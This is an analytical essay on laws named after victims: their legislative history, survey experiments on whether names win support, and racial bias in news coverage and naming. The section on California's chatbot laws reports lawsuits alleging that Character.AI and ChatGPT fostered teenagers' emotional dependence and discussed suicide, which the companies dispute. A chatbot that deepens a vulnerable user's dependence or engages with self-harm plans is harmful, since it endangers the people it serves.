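Her evidence counts strongly against the idea that legislators write these laws hastily in the days after a tragedy. The conclusion about exploitation probably goes too far. Every bill in the sample passed, so the sample can't show whether a name improves a bill's chances. That would require a comparison with named bills that failed, and the Haight bills show that some did. Most bills in Congress fail and sponsors often try again, so many statutes without a victim's name must also have had earlier versions that failed. If around half of them did, then 26 out of 47 is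 unremarkable.

The three cases above are the only ones in which the victim clearly can't have inspired the original proposal. In the other 23, someone may have drafted the first bill because of the victim and added the name later. Aimee's Law, for example, puts pressure on states that release violent offenders early. It is named after Aimee Willard, whom a paroled murderer killed in 1996, and its unnamed predecessor dates from 1998, so her death could have prompted it. The delay of nearly five years is also ambiguous. Fanarraga takes it as a sign that legislators search old cases for a suitable victim, but a family may need that long to find a sponsor.

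Some of her other comparisons are also shaky. She notes that these laws cluster in election years, but Congress holds elections every even-numbered year, which is also when unfinished bills are about to expire. Republicans sponsored 31 of the 47 laws but only 41% of federal laws overall. However, they controlled the House, where most of these laws started, for about two-thirds of the period, and the overall figure seems to also cover earlier decades of Democratic control. She also makes a small counting error, since her totals for House and Senate bills add up to 48, not 47.

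The three explanations aren't mutually exclusive, as Fanarraga acknowledges. A mother may want to honour her child while a senator wants to pass a bill he wrote years ago, and both can be sincere. This seems to have happened with Adam's Law.

### From SB 243 to Adam's Law

The death of a different boy prompted California's first chatbot bill. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of using Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that its chatbot had made him emotionally dependent and contributed to his death. The company contested the claims but agreed to settle in January 2026.

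Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, and Garcia testified in favour of it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a stricter bill, AB 1064, the following month. Both bills had already been introduced when Adam Raine died that April, aged 16, in Orange County, California.

His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in August. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for homework in 2024 and came to rely on it for emotional support and advice about his suicidal thoughts. They allege, Wolffe reports in *She says ChatGPT is responsible for her son's death*, that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" and that this overrode its safety protocol when a user expressed a wish to self-harm.

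OpenAI denied responsibility in a court filing that November. It argued that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had broken the terms of use. His mother later told California senators that the family believed he would not have been suicidal without ChatGPT. She also said that the chatbot had mentioned suicide almost 1,300 times, about six times as often as he had. The two sides therefore disagree about what caused his death as well as whether the safeguards were good enough. The suit was still before San Francisco Superior Court when she testified in 2026.

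On 16 September 2025, Matthew Raine and Garcia testified at a US Senate hearing on chatbots. California's legislators had passed SB 243 and AB 1064 a few days earlier, but Governor Gavin Newsom had not yet decided whether to sign either bill.

The Raines wanted the governor to sign AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of certain kinds of harm. SB 243 required much less, mainly crisis referrals and reminders that the user is talking to an AI. Its critics argued that legislators had weakened it after hearing from industry, and three organisations withdrew their support in the last days of the session, according to Wolffe in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users*. One of the three was Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group.

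On 13 October Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064, the stricter bill. He wrote in his veto message that AB 1064 was so broad it might effectively ban children from using conversational chatbots. He also promised to work with legislators to build on SB 243 in 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California delivers a new batch of AI-related legislation* (2025).

In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media announced a joint California ballot measure on children and chatbots, after preparing rival ones. This probably gave the legislature another reason to act, because it can rarely amend a measure once voters have approved it.

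Padilla's new bill was SB 1119, and a similar bill, AB 2023, went through the Assembly. Maria Raine came to Sacramento to support both. She told reporters that she was "mortified as a mother and as a therapist" that ChatGPT had known about her son's plans and nobody had been alerted. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had spent $13.5 million on lobbying in 2025, opposed the bills, as did the industry group TechNet. They argued that the bills defined harm too broadly and might also cover adults. The Children's Advocacy Institute opposed the bills as too weak, because they did not prohibit companies from emotionally manipulating children into coming back.

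Senator Steve Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks jointly authored the final bill, and Wicks said they had negotiated with stakeholders for months. The bill passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to Padilla's office. By then OpenAI supported it. The company said the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", CalMatters reported. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026, about 17 months after Adam Raine's death.

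### How well the theories fit the dates

Kingdon's theory fits best. Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had both introduced chatbot bills before Adam Raine died, and both authored the law named after him. Padilla's office says the law extends SB 243 and builds on AB 1064. When 2026 began, Governor Newsom had already said, in his October 2025 promise, that he wanted a new bill on the subject.

The window stayed open longer than the theory would suggest. More than a year passed between the Raines' lawsuit and Newsom's signature, perhaps because new events kept renewing attention. Legislators were evidently responding to more than one family's story. CalMatters describes Raine's death as one of a string of incidents that alarmed parents. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion to settle a group of states' claims that it knowingly damaged teenagers' mental health. The chatbot law was also one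 of 13 bills on children's online safety that Newsom signed on the same day.

The case may also have influenced the bill's content, which Kingdon's theory alone wouldn't predict. Maria Raine complained that nobody had been notified, and Adam's Law requires companies to notify a parent if there is a credible threat of imminent self-harm. The main provisions of SB 243 did not include such a duty. The timing suggests a connection, but others also had reasons to propose parental alerts. A fair test would compare successive drafts of the bill.

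Birkland's theory gets mixed support. Adam Raine's death had no visible effect on legislation for four months, until his parents sued, so the lawsuit was the focusing event. The suit came when both 2025 bills were well advanced, and AB 1064, the one his parents wanted, still did not become law. California also had no fourteen-year deadlock to break, since it had passed a chatbot law within nine months of its introduction. The theory better explains the lopsided votes of 2026. Children's safety is much less polarising than nuclear power, and Wolffe reported that even a federal government opposed to AI regulation did not intend to challenge state laws passed in the name of protecting children.

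The dates provide the least evidence about cascades. A reputational cascade would produce near-unanimous votes, because few politicians want to vote against a law named after a dead child, but so would sincere agreement. OpenAI's support is just as hard to interpret. The company may have liked the final text, or it may not have wanted to be seen fighting a law named after the boy whose parents were suing it.

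Descriptions of the case show some sign of an informational cascade. Padilla's office wrote that Adam Raine died "after coaching by ChatGPT", and CalMatters wrote that he had received "tips" from it. Neither presented this as an allegation, although OpenAI disputes its responsibility. Someone who reads both accounts may see two independent sources for a claim that probably comes from the same lawsuit. Legislators don't need to settle what caused one death before regulating a product, but they should know that the question is still open.

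Other facts fit the cascade theory badly. Opponents spoke up, and Newsom vetoed the stricter bill less than two months after the lawsuit. SB 243 seems to have become weaker while the Raine case was becoming famous. Bauer-Kahan's argument for the 2026 bills also did not depend on overestimating the risk. She said that the state "would recall anything that killed a few children", and people can agree with that while knowing that the harm is rare.

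By Fanarraga's criteria, Adam's Law would count as both honouring and exploitative, because the Raines campaigned for it and thanked its authors, who already had an agenda on chatbots. It is hard to call this exploitation in the ordinary sense when the parents and the legislators wanted similar things. The law also seems unlikely to be purely symbolic, because it includes independent audits and lets families sue.

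The victim's name is only one of several differences that could explain why Newsom signed SB 1119 a year after vetoing AB 1064, which had no name attached. AB 1064 would have kept some chatbots away from children altogether, while SB 1119 sets conditions for offering them to children, which addresses the objection in his veto message. OpenAI's support, the ballot measure and the Meta settlement were also new.

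Newsom already knew about the Raine case when he vetoed the first bill, so any effect the name had was on top of a story that everyone involved had heard. It's also unclear when legislators added the name, because Wolffe's report from the committee stage refers to the bills only by number. The history of Adam's Law includes one veto and one signature, with at least four changes in between, so it can't isolate the effect of the name. That would require comparing the same text under different names.

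## Does a victim's name win support?

A survey can easily compare support for the same bill under different names, which is hard to do in a legislature. Researchers randomly assign people to read a short description of a bill with or without a victim's name, then ask how strongly they support the bill. Because the assignment is random, any large difference between the groups should come from the wording.

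### Named bills against unnamed ones

In *Driving Public Support*, the criminologist Socia (2022) ran such an experiment through an August 2020 survey of 1,000 American adults by the polling company YouGov. They all read that a state legislator had proposed dramatic new penalties for using a hand-held phone while driving. Socia wanted a subject that people would have opinions about but that wouldn't horrify them into supporting almost any punishment.

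One group read that the bill was a response to recent high-profile accidents. The other eight groups read about one pedestrian, killed on the pavement by a driver who was checking email, and the bill had the pedestrian's first name. Across these eight groups, the victim was a child or an adult, male or female, and white or African American. The white victims were called Trisha or Shawn, and the African American victims were called Latisha or DeShawn.

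About half of all respondents strongly supported the bill. The odds of strong support were 1.61 times as high for a named bill as for the unnamed one. If the nine groups were equal in size, roughly 51% of those who read a named bill strongly supported it, against 39% of those who read the unnamed one. But only about 110 people would have read the unnamed version, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from two to twenty percentage points. Support for penalties such as fines, community service and a month without a licence was also higher for a named bill, by about a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 6.

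Support rose most for laws named after Black victims, although Socia had expected a white girl's name to attract the most support and an African American man's the least. Only the laws named after an African American woman, girl and boy had clearly more support than the unnamed bill. The law named after a white woman had the least support of the eight named laws. Strong support was 23 percentage points lower for the adult Trisha than for the adult Latisha, and 15 points lower than for the adult Shawn. The victim's age made no clear difference, even though many real laws are named after children.

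Socia's main explanation is the timing. The survey followed the protests of summer 2020 over the treatment of Black Americans, when campaigners were also pressing for "Breonna's Law", named after Breonna Taylor, a Black woman whom police had shot dead in Louisville. Respondents may have been unusually sympathetic to Black victims, and to Black women in particular. This is plausible, but Socia acknowledges that one survey can't show a change over time. Some of the ranking may also be luck. After a correction for the number of comparisons, the only clear difference in strong support among the named laws was between the adult Latisha's and Trisha's laws.

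In *The power of victim narrative*, Reed, Hanzelin and colleagues (2026) found large effects with different bills. In their first experiment, 112 university students read a bill to restrict solitary confinement in juvenile detention. Half also read about Rosemary, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after six weeks in solitary. Everyone who read her story voted for the bill, compared with 73% of the others, according to ScienceBlog's *Victim-Named Laws Win More Votes Whether the Policy Works or Not*.

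In the second experiment, 194 adults from a national online pool considered a bill that would make people on parole wear drug and alcohol monitors. Of those who read about a teenager killed by an intoxicated driver, 79% supported the bill, compared with 62% of those who read only the bill.

Part of the gain in the first experiment came from better understanding. Petrova (2026) reports in *The psychological power of naming legislation after victims* that some students who read only the legal text voted against the bill because they thought it promoted solitary confinement. Nobody who had read Rosemary's story made that mistake. A story would have helped those students vote for what they wanted.

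The second experiment suggests that a victim's story may distract people from a bill's practical problems. Some people who read the plain bill worried about its expense or practicality, but ScienceBlog reports that none of those who read the story mentioned either. The bill was based on Amelia's Law, which Tennessee's legislature passed unanimously after a recently paroled driver on drugs killed 16-year-old Amelia Keown. A year later, the law was still unenforced because the departments responsible did not have the monitors.

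### The name without the story

In Socia's experiment and the first two by Reed and colleagues, only the people who saw a victim's name read how the victim had died, so either the name or the account of the death could have raised support. Socia lists this as a limitation and suggests that the results might have been different if the name alone had changed.

In their third experiment, Reed and colleagues tested the effects of a victim's name and story separately. Each of 365 undergraduates read a bill with the name, the story, both or neither. The story raised support substantially. The name alone raised it slightly on a graded scale, but the difference was not statistically significant on the main measures, according to Petrova.

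An earlier experiment found little benefit from a victim's name. Sheppard, Moshirnia and Sullivan (2022), in *Do Law Titles Affect Their Favorability and Memorability?*, asked 524 American adults to rate three bills on a ten-point scale. One bill, meant to appeal to the left, addressed racial bias in police facial recognition. Another, meant to appeal to the right, limited pandemic restrictions on churches. The third, meant to appeal to both sides, made it easier to adopt children affected by the opioid crisis. The researchers randomly titled each bill with a number, its sponsors' surnames, an acronym or a victim's name, such as "Reverend Tim's Law" for the churches bill.

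Left-leaning people gave almost the same ratings whatever the title. Right-leaning people gave the victim-named bills an average of 6.53 and the numbered ones 6.54. The one large difference was for the churches bill, which right-leaning people rated 8.5 when its title was the acronym SPIRIT but 6.4 when it was Reverend Tim's Law.

Sheppard and colleagues conclude that titles can manipulate opinion and that Congress should restrict them. The evidence for this is thin. Only 126 right-leaning people took part, of whom 21 saw the SPIRIT title, and this was the only clear effect among six combinations of bill and political side. That is too little to conclude that victims' names reduce conservatives' support, but the experiment does count against the idea that a name by itself gives a bill a large boost.

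Naming a bill after a victim helped people remember its title. After a 90-second word game, 60% of those who had seen the facial recognition bill under a victim's name recalled its title, compared with 24% for the numbered version and 77% for the acronym. The victim's name did not help people remember what the bill did, which more than 88% got right under every title.

Other kinds of title may do more for a bill's popularity. For *Manipulating Public Law Favorability*, Jones surveyed undergraduates at the University of Stirling in Scotland, who preferred bills with "evocative" titles to the same kind of bill with a technical title. The effect was small, and a title can be evocative without mentioning a victim.

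It is less clear why stories work. *Why Laws Named After Tragedies Win Public Support* (2026), a statement from the University of Texas at El Paso, where Reed works, calls sympathy a key factor. The experiments only partly support this. The story made people more sympathetic in both the second and third experiments. That increase statistically accounted for at least some of the extra support for the bill in the second experiment, but did not explain the extra support in the third.

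A story also conveys information. Someone who reads about Rosemary learns what solitary confinement can do to a teenager and what the bill is trying to stop. That information could raise support even in a reader who feels nothing. Some students misread the plain bill, which suggests that the information sometimes does raise support.

### The identifiable victim effect

Researchers, including Socia and Petrova, often explain the appeal of victim-named laws with the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more to one known person than to many unnamed ones. Most of the evidence for this effect comes from experiments on charitable giving.

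Identifying people usually means describing them, so donors may be responding to the description. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) tried to separate the two. They found that people gave more when the recipient had already been determined, even though they learned nothing personal about the recipient. If that is right, just knowing that there is a particular victim leads people to give more.

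Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The identified victim effect*, found that identifying victims made people more willing to contribute mainly when there was a single victim. Identifying the members of a group made almost no difference. Participants also reported the most distress over a single identified victim, which suggested that emotion was a major cause of the effect.

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) taught some potential donors that people give more to identifiable victims than to statistical ones, to test whether they would correct for this bias. Those donors gave less to the identifiable victim but no more to statistical victims. A legislator might conclude that warning people about emotive cases could reduce their concern for the person in the case without increasing it for anyone else.

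Later research has cast doubt on the whole effect. Lee and Feeley, whose work Socia cites in support of it, found an average correlation of just 0.05 in a meta-analysis of 41 studies, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in how much people help. The effect appeared reliable mainly under certain conditions, such as when an appeal was for money and showed a photograph of a child in poverty.

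Even a correlation of 0.05 may be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies, corrected for this bias, and estimated a correlation of 0.002, which is practically zero. They also tried to replicate the 2007 experiment and found no identifiable victim effect, according to *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's database of replications.

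A large replication of Kogut and Ritov's experiment also failed to reproduce the original result. In it, 1,835 Americans imagined that they had just earned $5 and could donate some of it towards a $500,000 treatment for either one sick child or eight. Some participants saw the children's names, ages and pictures. On average, people offered about $3 in every version. They offered no more to an identified child than to an unidentified one, and no more to eight children than to one. The $5 limit may have hidden a small difference, since many people offered the full amount.

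Reed and colleagues found that more people voted for a bill when it came with a victim's story than when it came with no victim at all. This is not surprising, because the story told readers about a harm and how the bill might prevent it. Studies of giving usually make a different comparison, between an identified victim and an unidentified one who has the same need. ScienceBlog's account of Reed's experiments wrongly calls the identifiable victim effect "robust and well-replicated", but the experiments do not depend on that effect.

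The failed replications are fairly consistent with the third experiment. If identifying a victim adds little once people know about the need, naming a bill after a victim should also add little once people know the story.

Only one bill in these experiments, on police facial recognition, seems to have concerned AI, and Sheppard and colleagues found that a victim's name made no significant difference to how either political side rated it. In the survey experiments in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who learned about deceptive uses of AI in elections became more likely to support strict oversight of AI in elections, and even a complete ban on developing and using AI. Among people not given this information, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a ban. Information about deception therefore raised support without a named victim. But a faked campaign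 message is a very different harm from a child's death, so this is weak evidence of how much a story like Adam Raine's would add.

### From survey respondents to legislators

A survey respondent reads one bill for a few minutes and gives an opinion that has no consequences, while a legislator has many other bills to consider and may have heard from the victim's family, the affected companies and party leaders. None of the experiments included a lobbyist arguing for amendments, a governor deciding whether to sign, or an opponent explaining what was wrong with the bill. A good counterargument might have cancelled some of the story's effect.

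The choice of bills also matters. Those in Reed's experiments were fairly popular even without a story, and Petrova notes that people might react differently to a highly partisan policy. Laci and Conner's Law, which became tied to the abortion debate, is a real example of such a policy. Nearly all the members who introduced the version with the victims' names were Republicans, so the names evidently did not end the party divide.

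People who work in legislatures tend to think names matter. Sheppard and colleagues cite interviews by Jones in which most of those involved in the federal process thought a bill's title might affect whether it becomes law. In 2019, South Carolina's state senators banned themselves from naming bills after people or animals, saying they wanted to keep emotion out of policymaking. Socia cites research on New York in which a victim's name served to "beat the hell out of the opposition".

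These beliefs deserve some weight, because legislators see pressures that a survey doesn't measure. A member willing to criticise a numbered bill may not want to be quoted attacking one named after a dead child. But insiders can misjudge what works, and they are likely to remember the named bills that passed better than those that failed. Oklahoma's Bobbi White Act, named after a teacher killed in a distracted-driving accident, would ban drivers from using electronic devices in school zones. Legislators first proposed it in 2017, and it had still not passed the state senate when Socia was writing.

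A more basic problem with applying these results to real legislation is that, in most of the experiments, the people who saw no name also heard no story. Real legislators usually hear the story whether or not the bill is named. Members of Congress knew about Elliston Berry when they voted on the Take It Down Act, and Governor Newsom knew about Adam Raine when he vetoed AB 1064, a year before he signed SB 1119. In practice, then, a sponsor is deciding whether to add a name to a bill whose story legislators will usually hear anyway. The third experiment by Reed and colleagues comes closest to testing that choice, and in it, the name added little.

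The votes on AI laws are consistent with this but can't prove it. Only two members of Congress voted against the Take It Down Act and no Kentucky legislator voted against SB 73, though neither law is named after a victim. The two named laws did no better, with nobody in Florida's Senate opposing Brooke's Law and four members of California's Assembly voting against Adam's Law.

A victim's name can add very little support at the voting stage when votes are already this lopsided. If a name had won over both House members who opposed the Take It Down Act, support would have risen from 99.5% to 100%. The surveys could find increases of 12 to 27 percentage points only because many respondents had not supported the plain version.

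Most bills fail before a final vote, so final votes are a poor place to look for the effect of a name. A name could help earlier, when a family is looking for a sponsor or a committee chair is deciding whether to schedule a hearing, or later, when a governor is deciding whether to veto the bill. The memory results make the earlier effect a little more plausible, because a bill may need months of attention and reporters and voters will find "Adam's Law" easier to remember than "SB 1119". But nobody in the experiment had to remember a title for longer than a few minutes, and people who remember a bill may not support it.

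A better test would follow named and unnamed bills on the same subject from introduction, including those that failed. Even then, the name's effect would be hard to separate from that of campaigning by the victim or family. In most of the cases Fanarraga studied, the victim or relatives had campaigned for legislation, and a family that lends its child's name to a bill may also testify, give interviews and keep calling legislators.

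## Who gets the news coverage, and who gets the law?

A victim-named law usually results from two choices. Journalists choose which harms to report, and legislators choose which of the harms they have heard about deserve a bill. Some families bypass journalists by going straight to a politician, as Elliston Berry's mother did. If the laws favour certain kinds of victim, the bias could come from journalists, legislators or both. Nearly all the research on this concerns American victims of crime, and most of it examines race and sex.

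### Missing white woman syndrome

Missing white woman syndrome is the tendency of news organisations to cover missing white women and girls far more than other missing people. The phrase is usually credited to a remark by the journalist Gwen Ifill at a 2004 panel discussion, which Greene (2022) describes in *Missing white woman syndrome*. Another television journalist was complaining that American networks had covered a figure-skating scandal at length while neglecting genocide abroad. Ifill interjected that news executives seemed keenest on missing white women, and the audience cheered.

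The phrase became famous well before there was much evidence for the pattern it describes. Sommers (2016), in *Missing White Woman Syndrome*, found only two earlier articles that directly examined the problem in the United States, both limited to children. Many researchers had studied race in crime news more generally, but they mostly looked at whether a victim appeared in the news at all, not how often.

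Sommers, a sociologist, therefore split the question in two. He first compared the missing people who appeared in the news with all the missing people in the FBI's files. Then he compared how much coverage the people in the news received.

He opens with two teenagers kidnapped in 2013. CNN's website ran more than twenty articles and thirty videos about Hannah Anderson, a white 16-year-old from California. Aaron Hubbard, a Black 17-year-old from Chicago, got a handful of short local stories and no national coverage. The two cases illustrate the idea but are not a test of it, because they differed in other ways too. For instance, the police had an early suspect only in Anderson's case.

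Sommers collected every article about a missing person that CNN and three newspapers in Minneapolis, Chicago and Atlanta published online in 2013. Black people and men were less likely than other missing people to appear in the news, and they got less coverage when they did. Half of the articles were about white women and girls, according to WVTF's *What We Know (And Don't Know) About 'Missing White Women Syndrome'* (2017).

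WVTF compares that half with white women's share of the national population, about a third, but their share of missing people is a more useful comparison. About 60% of the people in the FBI's files were white. If half of those were female, white women and girls made up about 30% of missing people but half of the people covered in the articles, about 1.7 times their share. The figure is rough because the FBI does not publish race and sex together or separate Latinos from white people. Sommers seems to have counted Latinas separately, in which case the true gap is wider.

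A single case can distort such totals. About a quarter of the articles on missing Latinas were about a man in Cleveland who had held three women captive for ten years. Only one of the three was Latina, and Sommers wondered whether the story would have received as much coverage if the other two had not been white.

The comparison group is a more serious problem. About 600,000 people go missing in the United States each year, and Greene notes that the large majority soon turn up safe, so reporters have little reason to cover most cases. Comparing news coverage with only the disappearances that looked dangerous would be fairer, but the FBI's summary figures don't allow this. Sommers concedes that white women's cases may more often have had unusual circumstances, which would explain some of the gap. He also had no measure of how attractive the missing people were, and his only measure of their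 wealth was the typical income in the area.

### Counting stories and counting people

In *Media Messages Surrounding Missing Women and Girls*, Slakoff and Fradella (2019) searched 11 American newspapers for 2010, 2011, 2017 and 2018. They read every sixth result and found 194 stories about missing women and girls whose race they could establish. To estimate how many missing women and girls there were of each race, they assumed that the racial breakdown was the same among them as among all missing people.

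The table compares that estimate with their count of stories. The last column uses their list of repeated names to count each woman or girl only once.

| Race | Estimated share of missing women and girls | Share of stories | Share of people in the stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 59% | 68% | 64% |
| Black | 34% | 20% | 22% |
| Other | 4% | 12% | 14% |

Black women and girls received 58% of the stories that their numbers would predict. White women and girls received nine percentage points more than their share, but repeat coverage accounts for much of this. Of the 19 people with two or more stories in the sample, 16 were white. Counting people instead of stories reduces the surplus for white women and girls to five points, which could easily be chance in a group of 162. The 12-point shortfall for Black women and girls is much harder to explain by chance.

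This sample has stronger evidence that newspapers overlooked missing Black women when choosing whom to cover than that they singled out white women. Women and girls of other races, such as Middle Eastern or Chinese, also appeared more often than expected, though in only 24 stories.

The researchers dropped another 42 stories in which they could not establish the person's race, mostly because the story gave no name. If all 42 were about Black women or girls, the Black share would rise to 34%, the share the base rate predicts. That is very unlikely, so at least some of the shortfall is probably real.

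This study's sample has no men in it, so it can't show whether a missing person's sex affects coverage, although some people cite it as evidence that it does. The evidence on sex comes mainly from Sommers. Men and boys made up slightly more than half of the roughly 613,000 people the authorities knew to be missing in 2018, so a smaller number of cases doesn't explain their lower coverage.

Slakoff and Fradella also summarise a 2017 study of Louisiana by Jeanis and Powers, which suggests that the phrase "missing white woman syndrome" is too narrow. Missing white people of both sexes got more coverage than missing people from minorities, and people over 50 got less than younger people. Other studies that Slakoff and Fradella review found that television news was less likely to cover missing Black children than missing white children.

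The pattern had apparently not faded by 2021. Columbia Journalism Review's *How much coverage are you worth* (2022) sampled 3,600 American news articles from that year about missing people and matched them to the Justice Department's database of missing persons. The magazine concluded that young, white women from big cities still had an advantage in coverage. An advertising agency worked on the project, so it was probably meant partly to persuade.

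Even the Black share of missing people is uncertain. Columbia Journalism Review cites a campaign group's figure of 38%, Greene cites an analysis in *The Guardian* that put it at 31%, and the FBI's figures for 2018 give 34%. But all three are well above the 20% of newspaper stories that Slakoff and Fradella found. The studies mostly find bias in the same direction, but they give much less evidence of its size than the fame of the phrase would suggest.

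### When Black victims get more coverage

News organisations do not always favour white victims. *US Fatal Police Shooting Analysis and Prediction* (2021) examined news reports on 2,472 people whom police had shot dead since 2016, and compared the victims' racial makeup with that of everyone police had shot dead. Every large outlet it examined, including Fox, over-represented Black victims. At NBC, Black victims' share of the reports was 15 percentage points higher than their share of the deaths, while white victims' share was 17 points lower. ABC over-represented Hispanic victims by 13 points.

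Editors may be choosing cases that fit a story their audience already follows. In coverage of police shootings, that story is often racial injustice, which a Black victim fits, while in coverage of missing people it is often an innocent young woman in danger. *Racial and gender differences in missing children's recovery chances* describes a similar reversal for sex, with women generally appearing less than men in the news but, in some studies, getting more coverage when they are victims.

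If this is right, a legislator who relies on the news will get a different distorted picture for each kind of harm. Nobody can assume that coverage of deepfakes or chatbots has the same bias as coverage of missing people.

### Who chooses the stories

WVTF gives two common explanations that blame news organisations. Most large American newsrooms are disproportionately white, and outlets may expect missing white women to bring in more readers and advertising. Greene adds that the 1996 killing of JonBenét Ramsey, a six-year-old beauty-pageant contestant in Colorado, drew huge television ratings, which gave broadcasters a reason to look for similar stories.

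It is less clear that audiences care more about white victims. Slakoff and Fradella cite a 2015 study by Conlin and Davie in which television viewers felt pity and sympathy for missing children regardless of the children's race. But people can feel equal sympathy for two children and still watch more coverage of one. Ratings are better evidence of what people watch, but they can't measure interest in stories that nobody broadcast.

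Carol Liebler, a communications researcher at Syracuse University, thinks the police have more influence than editors over which missing people get attention. She told reporters in 2021 that, in her work, police officials primarily determined this. Events in Washington, D.C., in 2017 partly support her view. Many people on social media believed that the number of missing Black and Latina girls in the city had suddenly risen. WVTF explains that the number had not risen, and that people had this impression because the police had started publicising cases more actively online.

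Liebler's explanation would also call for a different remedy, because if the police filter cases before reporters hear about them, a fair-minded editor could still publish a biased selection.

### Whose names are on the laws

Nobody keeps an official list of victim-named laws, so researchers have to build their own. For *Where is Latisha's Law?* (2017), the criminologists Kulig and Cullen searched for state and federal examples between March 2015 and June 2016 and found 51 laws from 1990 to 2016 that honoured victims of murder, rape and other violent crimes. Of these, 44 (86.3%) honoured white victims. A 2016 conference version of the paper listed 50 laws, 86.0% of which honoured white victims.

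Their list must be far from complete. Fanarraga found nearly as many laws at the federal level alone, though some of hers concerned illness or accidents. A search for these laws is most likely to find the famous ones, and a law is more likely to be famous if the case behind it was. News coverage could therefore have skewed the list towards white victims, even if legislators had treated every victim alike.

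In 2019 the Associated Press (AP) added more recent laws to Kulig and Cullen's list and counted again, in a story that iNFOnews carried. More than 80% of the laws honoured white victims, or groups that included at least one white person. About 6% were named after Black victims and 5% after members of other minorities. Because the two lists share so many laws, the AP's count isn't independent confirmation of the earlier one.

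Fanarraga counted people instead of laws, and of the 63 victims in her count, 47 were white and 11 were Black. The Black share, 17.5%, is nearly three times the AP's figure. The counting rule probably explains part of the difference. For example, the 2009 federal law on hate crimes is named after Matthew Shepard, who was white, and James Byrd Jr., who was Black. Byrd adds one Black victim to Fanarraga's total, but the AP's rule would put the law in the white category.

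The victims honoured in federal laws have also become somewhat more racially varied. All eight laws from the 1990s honoured white victims. Five of the 26 from the 2000s and three of the 13 from the 2010s included at least one person who was not white. But all four people with more than one federal law named after them were white.

In the essay *In Whose Name?*, Wood (2005) considered crime policies that legislators had enacted on behalf of particular victims and often named after them. She argued that these names fix an image of the crime victim as young, white, female and middle class, and that the policies punish most crime victims as well as offenders.

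Fanarraga's figures support only part of Wood's description. The victims were mostly white and fairly young, with a median age of 20, but they were not mostly female. There were 24 white women and girls, 23 white men and boys, seven Black men and boys, and four Black women and girls. Fanarraga did not record class.

Women's names do not dominate the laws, although we would expect them to if legislators simply copied the news and coverage of missing people were typical. One reason is that many laws concern other harms. Five of the 13 federal laws of the 2010s honoured people harmed at work, including police officers and a firefighter.

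Fanarraga suggests that the families of male victims may have campaigned especially well, and points to Adam Walsh's father. But they evidently did not campaign more often. Male victims or their families campaigned in 62.5% of cases, compared with 71% for the whole group, which implies roughly 80% for women and girls.

### How under-represented are Black victims?

A representation ratio divides a group's share of named laws by its share of victims. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal.

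The AP put the Black share of named laws at 6%. According to the FBI, 54.7% of American murder victims in 2019 whose race was known were Black, and the share was close to half for most of the previous three decades. Taking it as 50% for the whole period gives

0.06 ÷ 0.50 = 0.12

Black victims therefore had about one eighth as many laws as their share of homicides would predict. Any homicide share from 45% to 55% gives a ratio between 0.11 and 0.13. The choice of list makes a bigger difference, since Fanarraga's 17.5% gives a ratio of 0.35.

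The 6% is based on very few laws. If the AP's list was not much longer than Kulig and Cullen's 51, it included only about four laws named after Black victims. Two of them, Texas's Lavinia Masters Act (on untested rape kits) and Tennessee's JaJuan Latham Act (on drive-by shootings), had passed that same year. Four more would roughly double the ratio but still leave it far below 1. A similar calculation for AI would be meaningless because there are only two named AI laws.

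Homicide is also an imperfect comparison, because some of these laws concern other crimes, such as rape, and most homicides are not the kind that lead to a named law. Kulig and Cullen describe the typical honoree as someone vulnerable whom a predator pursued into a place that should have been safe. If Black people made up only 25% of the victims of such crimes, the ratio would be 0.24. For it to reach 1, they would have to make up just 6% of those victims, less than half their share of the population. This seems very unlikely, so the type of crime probably can't explain the whole gap.

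A higher ratio would not necessarily be good for Black Americans. Kulig told the AP that a law named after a white victim may still benefit people of all races, but civil-rights groups and defence lawyers object that the new criminal penalties fall disproportionately on Black people. If a punitive law does more harm than good, naming it after a Black victim would improve the ratio without reducing the harm.

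### Two killings in Ohio

The AP story focused on two murders in Ohio in 2017. Reagan Tokes, a 21-year-old psychology student, had just left her restaurant job when a man kidnapped her. He had left prison two months earlier and was wearing an electronic monitor. Alianna DeFreeze, who was 14, was on her way to early-morning tutoring in Cleveland when a man abducted her near a bus stop. Both killers raped their victims and had previous convictions for sex offences. Ohio named a law after Tokes, who was white, but not after DeFreeze, who was Black.

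DeFreeze's mother, Donnesha Cooper, did not learn her daughter was missing until four in the afternoon. The family sued the school for failing to tell them, and the school disputed their allegations. Cooper wanted a separate law, "Alianna's Alert", which would have required schools to tell parents within an hour if a child was absent without an excuse.

State Senator Sandra Williams proposed the bill but had to extend the limit to two hours to satisfy wealthier school districts. The provision passed the House at the end of 2018 as part of a large education bill that also covered teacher training and cybersecurity. Cooper pointed out to the AP that "they didn't even put [DeFreeze's] name on it."

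So DeFreeze's case changed the law, but a count of named laws would miss that change. In 2019 legislators were still responding to the Tokes case with a second bill, which contained provisions they had left out of the first. They were also considering Aisha's Law, named after a Black woman from Cleveland murdered by a former legislator, and Erin's Law, named after a white survivor of child sexual abuse.

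This comparison is better than most because the crimes were so alike. Both families also campaigned, so the difference can't be that only one was willing to. Representative Kristin Boggs, who sponsored the Tokes bill, credited the family's passionate lobbying and intense media attention, and said that "everyone saw a piece of themselves in her". Bias could work this way without anyone intending it, since legislators may identify more easily with victims who resemble them or their own children.

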